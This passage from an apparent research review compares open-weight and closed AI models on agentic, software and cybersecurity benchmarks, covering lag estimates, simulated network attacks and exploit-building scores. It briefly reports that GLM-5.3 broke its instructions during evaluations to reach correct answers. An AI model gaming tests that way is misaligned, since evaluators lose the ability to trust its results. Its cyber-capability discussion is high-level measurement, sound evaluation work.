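|---|---|---|---|---|
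| OmniGAIA | Gemini 3 Pro: 62.5 | Qwen-3-Omni (30 billion parameters): 13.3 | LongCat-Flash-Omni (560 billion): 11.1 | Yes |
| FinMTM, agent tasks | Gemini 3 Flash: 53.6 | Qwen3-VL-235B (235 billion): 35.2 | Qwen3-VL-235B: 35.2 | Yes |
| AgentVQA | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 58.5 | Qwen3.8 27B (27 billion): 50.9 | Kimi K3 (about 2.8 trillion): 48.3 | No |

On OmniGAIA, Qwen-3-Omni outperformed Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which scored 8.6%. Qwen-3-Omni has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. The 560-billion-parameter LongCat-Flash-Omni scored slightly lower than Qwen-3-Omni, so size alone can't explain the results.

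The required input types probably mattered more, because Li and colleagues compared models that accept pictures, video and sound, and few open-weight models do. DeepSeek-V3.2 handles only text, so it couldn't be included, although the researchers used it to explore the web for facts, build the chains of questions and grade the answers. The comparison therefore left out the best open-weight agents.

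A side experiment supports this reading. Li and colleagues let Qwen models that cannot process both images and sound call Qwen-3-Omni as a tool to handle the inputs they lack. A vision model that relied on Qwen-3-Omni for sound scored 18.1%, and a text-only model that relied on it for both sound and images scored 17.2%. Both scored higher than Qwen-3-Omni alone and made more than ten times as many tool calls.

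OmniGAIA's selection of closed models is also narrow, since all four come from Google. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the descriptions on which the questions are based, and Gemini 3 Pro helped to screen the questions. Human reviewers checked every question against the original media, which should have caught most errors, but the questions may still favour details that Gemini models tend to detect.

The models compared on OmniGAIA have closer release dates, with Qwen-3-Omni about two months older than Gemini 3 Pro. On AgentVQA, the dates may favour open-weight models, because GPT-6 Astra had already replaced GPT-5.6 Sol when the results came out.

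AgentVQA has the best-matched models, except that those unable to take video get 32 still frames instead. Every model receives the same questions without tools, including Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models available. The best open-weight result came from a model about a hundredth of Kimi K3's size, so including that small model doesn't make the open-weight group look weaker than it is.

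Among the tests that require action, FinMTM comes closest to a fair comparison, because the open-weight Qwen3-VL-235B is a large model and came out about three months before the closed Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen trailed by 18 points, a much smaller gap than the 49 points on OmniGAIA. However, FinMTM covers only financial research, which is one kind of exploration.

Well-matched comparisons of open and closed models are rare. *How far behind are open models?* compares two models only if each was plausibly the first open or closed model to pass a given score, and it excludes cases in which an untested model could change the result much. OmniGAIA might not meet these criteria. Moonshot AI's launch chart for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, also offers little evidence about how the model explores an unfamiliar environment, because the chart's 14 tests cover coding, science and knowledge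 work.

### Weak perception as an explanation

Open-weight models might trail because they misread what they see or hear. Even the best closed models have trouble with images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model sees a group of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

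That result shows a weakness in leading models, but it doesn't explain why open-weight models trail closed ones. Perception could explain the gap only if open-weight models were worse at it. The twelve models that Kelly and colleagues chart all come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They also chose questions partly because a failure by a leading model would be surprising, which affects the kinds of errors they found.

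Gupta and colleagues sorted the AgentVQA errors of only one model, the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. In questions about websites and apps, 78% of its errors came from failing to find the right part of the screen, and in games 71% came from misreading the state of play. It seldom misunderstood the task. Poor perception is therefore a plausible cause of low scores on AgentVQA, but the cause of the 7.6-point difference is unknown without the same analysis of Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8 27B.

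OmniGAIA does compare the errors of a closed and an open-weight model. A single answer can contain several kinds of error.

| Error on OmniGAIA | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen-3-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Misread images | 15.3% | 31.7% |
| Misheard sound | 14.4% | 33.9% |
| Used tools badly or not at all | 35.3% | 81.1% |
| Reasoned wrongly | 15.8% | 79.7% |

Qwen-3-Omni made perception errors about twice as often as Gemini 3 Pro, so perception probably explains part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. Qwen-3-Omni failed 86.7% of the questions, and its two kinds of perception error together affected at most 65.6%. It therefore failed at least 21% of the questions without any recorded perception error, and the true share is higher if some questions had both kinds.

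The reasoning errors are harder to interpret. A model that never looks up the second bridge's opening date has to guess it, and any calculation based on the guess will probably be wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that failed searches led to many of the later reasoning failures. If so, poor tool use partly explains the large difference in reasoning errors.

### Training that rewards thinking more than tool use

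Models may also explore too little because their training discourages it. Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) call this the "Thinking-Acting Gap" in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*. They studied open-weight Qwen3-VL models that could search the web, run Python code or zoom in on part of an image.

The models practised with a common training method called GRPO. A model tries the same question several times, here eight, and each try earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares each try with the group:

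credit = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes the steps in tries with positive credit more likely and the steps in tries with negative credit less likely.

Suppose a model uses a tool in two of its eight tries and both fail, while three of the six tries without tools succeed. The group average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each success gets a credit of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. Both tool calls therefore become less likely, even if using a tool was a good idea and the model only wrote a bad search query or made a small coding error. If all eight tries fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

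Kang and colleagues found that the models used tools in only about 30% of their tries, and that this share stayed roughly flat during training. On about 40% of the questions where a model used tools, all of its tool-using tries failed. The corresponding figure for tries without tools was about 25%.

The researchers' remedy, AXPO, targets questions on which every attempt with a tool has failed. It keeps the model's reasoning up to the tool call, then has the model rewrite the call in several ways. If a new version leads to a correct answer, training rewards both that call and the reasoning before it. Tool use rose by 28 percentage points during training. A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 62.3% on nine tests with AXPO, compared with 60.5% with ordinary training.

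The gains were largest on tests of fine visual detail, at 2.9 points, compared with 1.3 on search tests and 0.6 on reasoning tests. Many of the visual questions depend on small details in large images, where zooming in helps. Some errors that look like weak perception may therefore occur because the model didn't explore the image by zooming in.

OmniGAIA provides more direct evidence for the tool-use explanation. Li and colleagues trained Qwen-3-Omni further on successful examples of tool use and corrected versions of its own mistakes. The share of questions with poor tool use fell from 81.1% to 59.4%, and the score rose from 13.3% to 20.8%. Errors in reading images fell only from 31.7% to 30.3%, so better perception can't explain much of the improvement.

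But the retrained model still scored more than 40 points below Gemini 3 Pro, and its score on the hardest questions stayed at 9.0%. Kang and colleagues trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, all from one open-weight family. Closed labs may face the same problem in training, but they keep most of their methods for dealing with it secret. The two experiments show that more practice with tools improves small open-weight models, but they don't show whether a lack of practice holds back large ones like Kimi K3.

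## Results on long tasks in software and cybersecurity

An agent that builds a program or attacks a test network may work for hours, and each decision depends on earlier ones. If open-weight models are worse at acting than at answering questions, they should fall furthest behind on these tasks. Showing this would require a longer time lag on long tasks than on short ones. A wider score gap wouldn't be enough, because the same lag can produce a small score gap on one test and a large one on another.

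The best evidence comes from security testing, where evaluators have run the same models on short exercises and on long simulated attacks.

### Short exercises and a simulated network

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models on long software and cybersecurity tasks.

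The short test has 70 exercises, each of which tests a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts at each exercise and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

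The long test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and tries to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI averaged the number of steps the model completed.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed models, 70 exercises | Lag | Closest closed model, 32-step network | Lag |
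|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

Both models were further behind on the network. The table understates DeepSeek's lag there, because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was released.

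On the short exercises, GLM-5.2's four-month lag was the same at all four levels of difficulty. But the expert level had only eight exercises, so AISI could easily have missed a difference there. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence. It has far fewer simulated networks than exercises, although it says the results on its other networks were broadly similar. AISI also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped. It may have lacked the security skill for the next step, or the length of the task may have made it lose track of what it was doing.

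The estimates of the lag are also coarse, because a difference of one Opus version separates four months from nearly seven. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on one test and its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the other.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It chose the 70 exercises to compare new models with old ones, and on those exercises the lag has clearly shrunk. It is less clear that the lag has shrunk on long tasks, because almost seven months is still within the earlier range.

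A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one Opus run would therefore cover about 70 DeepSeek runs. Extra runs help if a model fails at random, but they do little if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

Kimi K3, released a month after GLM-5.2, reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a completed run shows that a model can break into a small, weakly protected network, but not that it can break into a well-guarded one.

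### How small errors add up

Small differences in reliability compound over the 32 steps of the simulated attack, as they did in the earlier fifty-step example. The table shows the share of runs a model would finish at different task lengths if, as before, a single mistake ended the run.

| Steps in the task | 99% reliable per step | 98% reliable per step | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 |
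| 5 | 95% | 90% | 5 |
| 32 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| 69 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| 300 | 5% | Under 1% | 5 |

The score gap grows from 1 point to 25 as the task lengthens, then shrinks again because both models nearly always fail.

In this example, the lag is the same for short and long tasks. The better model finishes half of all 69-step tasks and the weaker one finishes half of all 34-step tasks, so their time horizons differ by a factor of two. If horizons double every six months and the weaker model is open-weight, then six months ago the best closed model had the 98% success rate per step that the open-weight model has today, so its results were the same on tasks of every length. Compounding errors can therefore explain why the score gap widens on long tasks, but not why the lag would.

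If GLM-5.2 really is further behind on the network than on the exercises, it must have another weakness. It might keep poor track of what it has already tried, recover badly from setbacks, or lack a skill that one step requires.

The network results also fit the simple calculation poorly. Finishing one run in ten corresponds to a reliability of about 93% per step, and finishing six or seven in ten corresponds to 98% or 99%. But a model with 93% reliability at every step would complete only about 12 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17. Its failures must have come later in the chain than they would if every step were equally reliable. A likely reason, given in TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, is that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. With only ten runs, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere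 from below 1% to above 40%.

The security company Irregular thinks Kimi K3 trails closed models mainly in staying reliable and efficient over a long operation, and less in what it knows about security. Irregular's CyScenarioBench counts only attacks that a model completes from start to finish. According to the company's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, closed models recorded their first successes in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since recorded some too.

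Closed models have kept improving on this test. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists scores of 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Claude Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5.

### Long software projects

*AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, January 2026) is an early test of long software work. It groups 138 tasks into 32 scenarios. The tasks in each scenario build on one another, and a scenario takes an average of 90 tool calls and a million tokens. In one scenario, the model programs the board game Gomoku and then adds features to it over five rounds.

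A second AI model plays the customer. If the work meets fewer than 60% of the requirements, the simulated customer says which ones failed and why, and the model being tested tries again. Scripts and AI judges score the result. The AI judges' ratings agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 50 tasks.

GPT-5.2 scored highest overall at 56.5%, and GLM-4.6 was the best open-weight model at 38.6%. The five closed models averaged 48.4%, and the four open-weight models averaged 32.1%. The gap varied greatly by type of work.

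| Kind of work | Best closed score | Best open-weight score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 60.7 | 59.2 | 1.5 |
| Websites, visible part | 81.0 | 64.3 | 16.7 |
| Using outside services | 68.6 | 49.8 | 18.8 |
| Server software | 61.0 | 24.3 | 36.7 |
| Research | 71.4 | 34.4 | 37.0 |
| Code generation | 50.7 | 11.9 | 38.8 |

All six kinds of work involve long tasks, so length alone can't explain why the gap is almost zero for games and close to 40 points for code generation. Much of the closed models' lead in code generation comes from GPT-5.2, and no other closed model scored above 26.4%.

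AgencyBench covers models from 2025, and developers have since replaced nearly all of them. On newer software tests, the best open-weight models score much closer to closed models. Mozilla lists Kimi K3 at 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. On FrontierSWE, which uses difficult software engineering projects, Kimi K3 scored 81.2 and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.6. Mozilla notes that the models' developers ran most of these tests themselves.

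FrontierSWE's own ranking gives some independent support. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Fable 5, while GLM-5.2 was fifth. Z.ai released the two models two months apart, so a weakness on long software tasks can evidently shrink quickly. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes the entire improvement to further post-training of the same base model.

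### Time horizons

Time horizons show most directly how the gap relates to task length. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known figures, but it has tested few open-weight models. According to a comment under *How far behind are open models?*, METR's latest test of a Chinese model was of Kimi K2 in November 2025. METR estimated that Kimi K2 could complete 58-minute tasks half the time and 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. That put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released about nine months earlier.

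Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's data and estimated a much shorter lag of about 4.4 months. It also estimated that closed models' time horizons are 1.74 times as long as those of open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so by that ratio the corresponding horizon for an open-weight model would be about 7 hours.

The limit on task length is less sharp than Mozilla suggests in concluding that either kind of model can do a job of under eight hours and neither can do one of more than twelve. A simple rule is that a model's odds of success equal its horizon divided by the task's length. Under this rule, the closed model would finish 60% of eight-hour tasks and the open-weight model 46%. On 20-hour tasks, they would still finish about 38% and 26%.

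The fit also gives doubling times of 3.9 months for open-weight models and 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But the data include so few open-weight models that one unusually good or bad result could considerably change both their trend and the forecast. Mozilla makes open-source software and argues for open AI, so it has an interest in showing a narrow gap. Its estimate of 4.4 months is still close to the four months Epoch AI found on its general index.

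The lag seems somewhat longer on hacking tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks in which open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. Closed models' horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open-weight model's horizon would be about half as long as the best closed model's.

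These horizons depend heavily on how many tokens the tester lets the model use. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. This increase is larger than the estimated difference between open-weight and closed models, so testers need to give both the same limit when comparing their horizons.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a longer lag in hacking ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The comparison uses a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which in June combined about fifteen security benchmarks.

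AISI compared new results with its own older ones and found that the gap had narrowed to between four and seven months. Barry's figure of six to seven months doesn't contradict that finding, because it is a single estimate from a different collection of tests. Without an earlier estimate from the same index, it can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

The tests also emphasise different skills. Most of the benchmarks in the index measure how well a model builds exploits (working attacks that use a known flaw), while AISI's 70 exercises cover a broader range. An open-weight model could therefore be four months behind across that range and seven months behind at building exploits. But the two sources aren't fully independent, because the index includes AISI's results.

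In AISI's study, the open-weight models matched closed models released in November 2025 and February 2026, but closed models had since moved ahead. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and Epoch AI estimates that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. AISI had warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match those jumps.

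After a jump like that, open-weight models can improve a lot without passing the next record set by a closed model, and their measured lag grows by a day every day until one does. The lag on the cyber index could therefore have grown over the summer even if open-weight models were improving as fast as before.

### Whether an open-weight model has matched Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software, so it was never part of the public frontier. Security researchers nevertheless use it most often for comparison. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found it significantly better than earlier models at multi-step attacks.

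The first claims that an open-weight model had matched a closed one came in June and concerned finding software flaws. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at targeted bug-finding. Central to the claim was a test by the security company Semgrep that covered one type of flaw. Each system received an F1 score, which rewards finding real flaws without raising false alarms. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, and Semgrep's own software scored 53% to 61%.

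This is weak evidence of a match, because Mythos Preview's clear advance was in turning flaws into working exploits rather than finding them. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

GLM-5.3 has a much stronger claim. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives its CyberGym score as 84.5%, against 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, so a near-tie is weak evidence that the models are equally capable. GLM-5.3's 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit building, is more informative. UK AISI and CAISI had measured 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for Kimi K3 on the same test. GLM-5.3's developer reported its score, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超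 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Anthropic has compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Abdullahi (2026) summarised GLM-5.3's result in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* as close but not equal to Mythos Preview's. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits when open-weight ones look dangerous, though few others have enough access to Mythos Preview to make the comparison.

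Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reaches the same conclusion, although he has defended open-weight models against what he considers exaggerated fears. He argues that GLM-5.3 has crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures", but this claim is too strong for long attacks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten runs. It was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten runs. The best comparable result for an open-weight model is Kimi K3's single success on the first network.

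Irregular has tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model succeeded at some multistage attacks but, in separate evaluations, broke its instructions to reach the right answers. A test that checks only the final answer would count those answers as successes.

Some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to defenders in April, which caused the alarm, was much stronger. An open-weight model that matches the unfinished version therefore may not match the April one.

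On the available evidence, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 has come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits but hasn't matched it at completing long attacks. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend, so open-weight models that stayed four months behind the trend would have taken about eleven months to reach it, until around March 2027. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only four months after Mythos Preview, in August 2026, although Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two more weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

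### When a developer limits the skill

A model may also score low on a hacking test because its developer tried to limit misuse, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data.

The usual test procedure would overstate how far behind a model is if its developer filtered its training data to limit its abilities. When UK AISI and CAISI tested American closed models alongside Kimi K3, they used versions of the closed models with safeguards switched off to measure their maximum ability. Evaluators can't similarly restore abilities that the filtering removed, so part of the filtered model's measured lag behind those closed models would result from its developer's decision.

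## How test design changes the measured gap

Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four to six months on tests with public questions, and by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. These estimates come from *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks that Håvard Ihle and co-authors posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026. The private tests also cover different subjects, and evaluators run them under different conditions, so secrecy may not explain the whole difference. If it does, public scores make open-weight models look much closer to the frontier than they are.

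### Seventeen benchmarks and about 110 crossings

The researchers set a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time from when the first closed model crosses it to when the first open-weight model does. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025. Each of those thresholds gives a lag of 4.3 months, dated to R1's release. Eight private and nine public benchmarks produced about 110 data points.

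An open-weight model often crosses several thresholds at once. Suppose closed models reach 20% on a test in January, 25% in March and 30% in May, and an open-weight model scores 31% in September. The lags are eight, six and four months, so the average is six, even though the open-weight model reached the 30% threshold only four months after closed models did. The six-month average includes the wait between open-weight releases, as does Epoch AI's daily average.

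Claude Opus 4.7 first decided which crossings to exclude on the grounds that an untested model might have crossed earlier. Whenever the researchers overruled it, they restored a crossing it had excluded.

On both public and private tests, the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. The public and private groups have no benchmark in common, so one faulty test can't explain the shared trend. But R1 came out that month, and any later lag will look like growth when measured from the lowest point. The result shows that R1's near-parity didn't last, not that the gap has widened steadily.

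SemiAnalysis reached the opposite conclusion with a different method. It measured how long open-weight models took to catch the first closed model of each era, on tests chosen for that era, and found that the time roughly halved from one era to the next. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. However, one closed model per era is little evidence for a trend, and the 17-benchmark study counts every threshold it can.

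Most of the study's 17 benchmarks aren't agentic. They include tests of school mathematics, science questions and puzzles. Terminal-Bench and METR's time horizons are the clearest exceptions. The study is therefore better evidence about the general gap than about the gap on agentic work.

### Whether open-weight developers train to the test

The study suggests two reasons why open-weight models do better on public tests. Their developers may fail to remove test questions from the training data, which is called contamination. They may also tune their models towards the tests without any questions leaking. SemiAnalysis points out that a developer can easily build practice environments that closely mimic a public benchmark's tasks. Training in these environments improves a model at those tasks, but the improvement may not carry over to other work. The researchers therefore suspect that the gap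 is even larger on real jobs than on private tests.

Closed models have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a public set of 500 software problems taken from real projects. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three closed models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for memorized details of each problem. All three reproduced details of some original fixes. Given one problem's ID, Gemini reproduced the corrected code with its line numbers. OpenAI didn't test any open-weight models, so its result can't show which group had more of the answers in its training data.

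*MCP-Atlas* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, and its results suggest the opposite. The benchmark tests how well models use real online tools. Its creators published half of the tasks and withheld the rest.

| Models | Public score minus private score, in points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | +8.4 |
| Google | +5.2 |
| Anthropic | +4.8 |
| Open-weight models | +3.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.8 |

Open-weight models show a smaller difference between the two halves than models from any of the three closed developers. The opposite would be expected if open-weight developers had trained harder on public tests. The benchmark's creators warn that they compared only a few models and that the pattern doesn't prove contamination. The two halves may also differ in ways that favor some models.

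Open-weight models can also do well on private tests. The company blog Gradient reports that Kimi K3 came third on a Vals AI index that uses private tasks in finance, law, tax, healthcare and coding, behind Claude Fable 5 at 75.1% and Claude Opus 5 at 74.8%.

To isolate the effect of publication, an evaluator would need a private twin of a public test, with questions of the same kind and difficulty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the calculation:

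inflation = score on the public test − score on the matched private test

It describes one such twin of a question-and-answer benchmark, and the twin passed four statistical checks of similarity to the original. Of the 20 models tested, some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public version. Calculating this difference separately for open-weight and closed models would show whether one group gains more. This comparison isn't possible with the 17-benchmark study because its private tests aren't twins of its public ones.

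### Other reasons for a longer private lag

In the 17-benchmark study, open-weight models lag most on the three reasoning tests. All three are private, so the researchers can't separate the effect of test type from the effect of secrecy, though they think secrecy is probably the more important factor.

Open-weight models may also appear to lag further behind on private tests because of faults at the outside hosts that evaluators use to keep the questions secret. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and changed only the host. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on some hosts and below 40% on others, according to The Decoder. Some hosts cut answers short, returned nothing or rejected requests when they were busy.

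Epoch AI counted those failures as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally doesn't do in its published results, so the lowest scores exaggerate the problem. But hosts had more trouble with GLM-4.6 than with an older model, and evaluators want to test new models as soon as they can. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI also found widespread differences between its own API and outside hosts, and traced many of its users' odd benchmark scores to incorrect settings.

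A model can also be the first to cross a score threshold through luck. Suppose five closed models and one open-weight model all have a true score of 48% on a test, with a typical measurement error of three points. The open-weight model has about a 25% chance of scoring above 50%, while the chance that at least one closed model does so is about 77%. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models tend to cross thresholds too early. This exaggerates the lag on both public and private tests, but it can explain the longer lag on private tests only if the imbalance is worse there.

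Some closed developers have also had access to private test questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. On the two ARC-AGI puzzle tests in the study, closed models receive the questions through their developers' own servers, while open-weight models receive them through outside hosts. Any leak would therefore raise the closed models' scores and lengthen the lag. Open-weight scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a public test, include some that developers reported themselves, which may shorten the lag there.

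All of these problems except the type of test make the measured lag on private tests longer than the true one, or the lag on public tests shorter. Eight to ten months is therefore probably too high. A lag based only on WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons would be easier to trust, because each has a single evaluator that runs every model, and none of their questions are known to have leaked to a closed developer.

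### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI avoids the hosting problem by downloading open-weight models and running them on its own servers. For its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, it ran nine current benchmarks and combined the results with older ones using item response theory. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

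Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI found a similar mismatch with DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. The model appeared about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on tests CAISI had fixed in advance. A developer can create part of such a difference by reporting its model's best results, without training on any test questions. CAISI's result also shows that an eight-month lag can appear without faults at outside hosts.

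CAISI used two software tests. In SWE-bench Verified, which is public, a model has to fix reported problems in existing projects. In PortBench, which CAISI built and hasn't published, it has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

| Model | Access | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, restricted | 89.6 | 80.1 |
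| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open weights | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 73 | 41 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one. Comparing these gaps directly can exaggerate how much the public test favors open-weight models. Scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, so the same difference in ability produces a smaller gap near the top. Comparing log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds of success) corrects for this.

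| GLM-5.2 compared with | Public gap in points | Private gap in points | Public gap in log-odds | Private gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.7 | 36.3 | 0.34 | 1.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14.3 | 38.4 | 1.04 | 1.73 |

The difference between public and private results depends heavily on which closed model GLM-5.2 is compared with. The gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, measured in log-odds, is nearly five times as large on private tests as on public ones. With Opus 4.8, the gap is about the same on both, although CAISI's margins of error allow for a moderate difference in either direction.

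Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test but loses to it by 17 on the private one. If GLM-5.2's drop is proof of training to the test, Opus 4.8 is suspect as well. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.5 is unusually good at rewriting programs. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, scores almost the same as the two open-weight models on both tests, so closed models can also have a decent public score and a poor private one.

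The conversion to log-odds is rough. CAISI's scores on both tests are shares of test cases passed, not tasks completed, and one missing feature can make a program fail many cases. GPT-5.5's odds on PortBench are about five times GLM-5.2's, but that doesn't mean it is five times as likely to produce a working program. Log-odds also correct only for a test's difficulty, not for how sharply its scores rise with a model's ability. If scores rise more sharply on PortBench, that could account for some of the larger gap there.

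CAISI's results on a hard public test support this explanation. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%, a gap of 1.31 in log-odds. This is not far below the gap on PortBench.

SWE-bench Verified may also hide differences between models because many of its tasks are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't reliably solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In one task, the hidden tests required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned. Even a skilled model will usually fail such a task unless it has memorized the original fix, so the scores of good models bunch together. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of that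 benchmark's tasks were also broken.

### Choice of harness and scoring rule

Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Both shifts are larger than the 6-point gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark.

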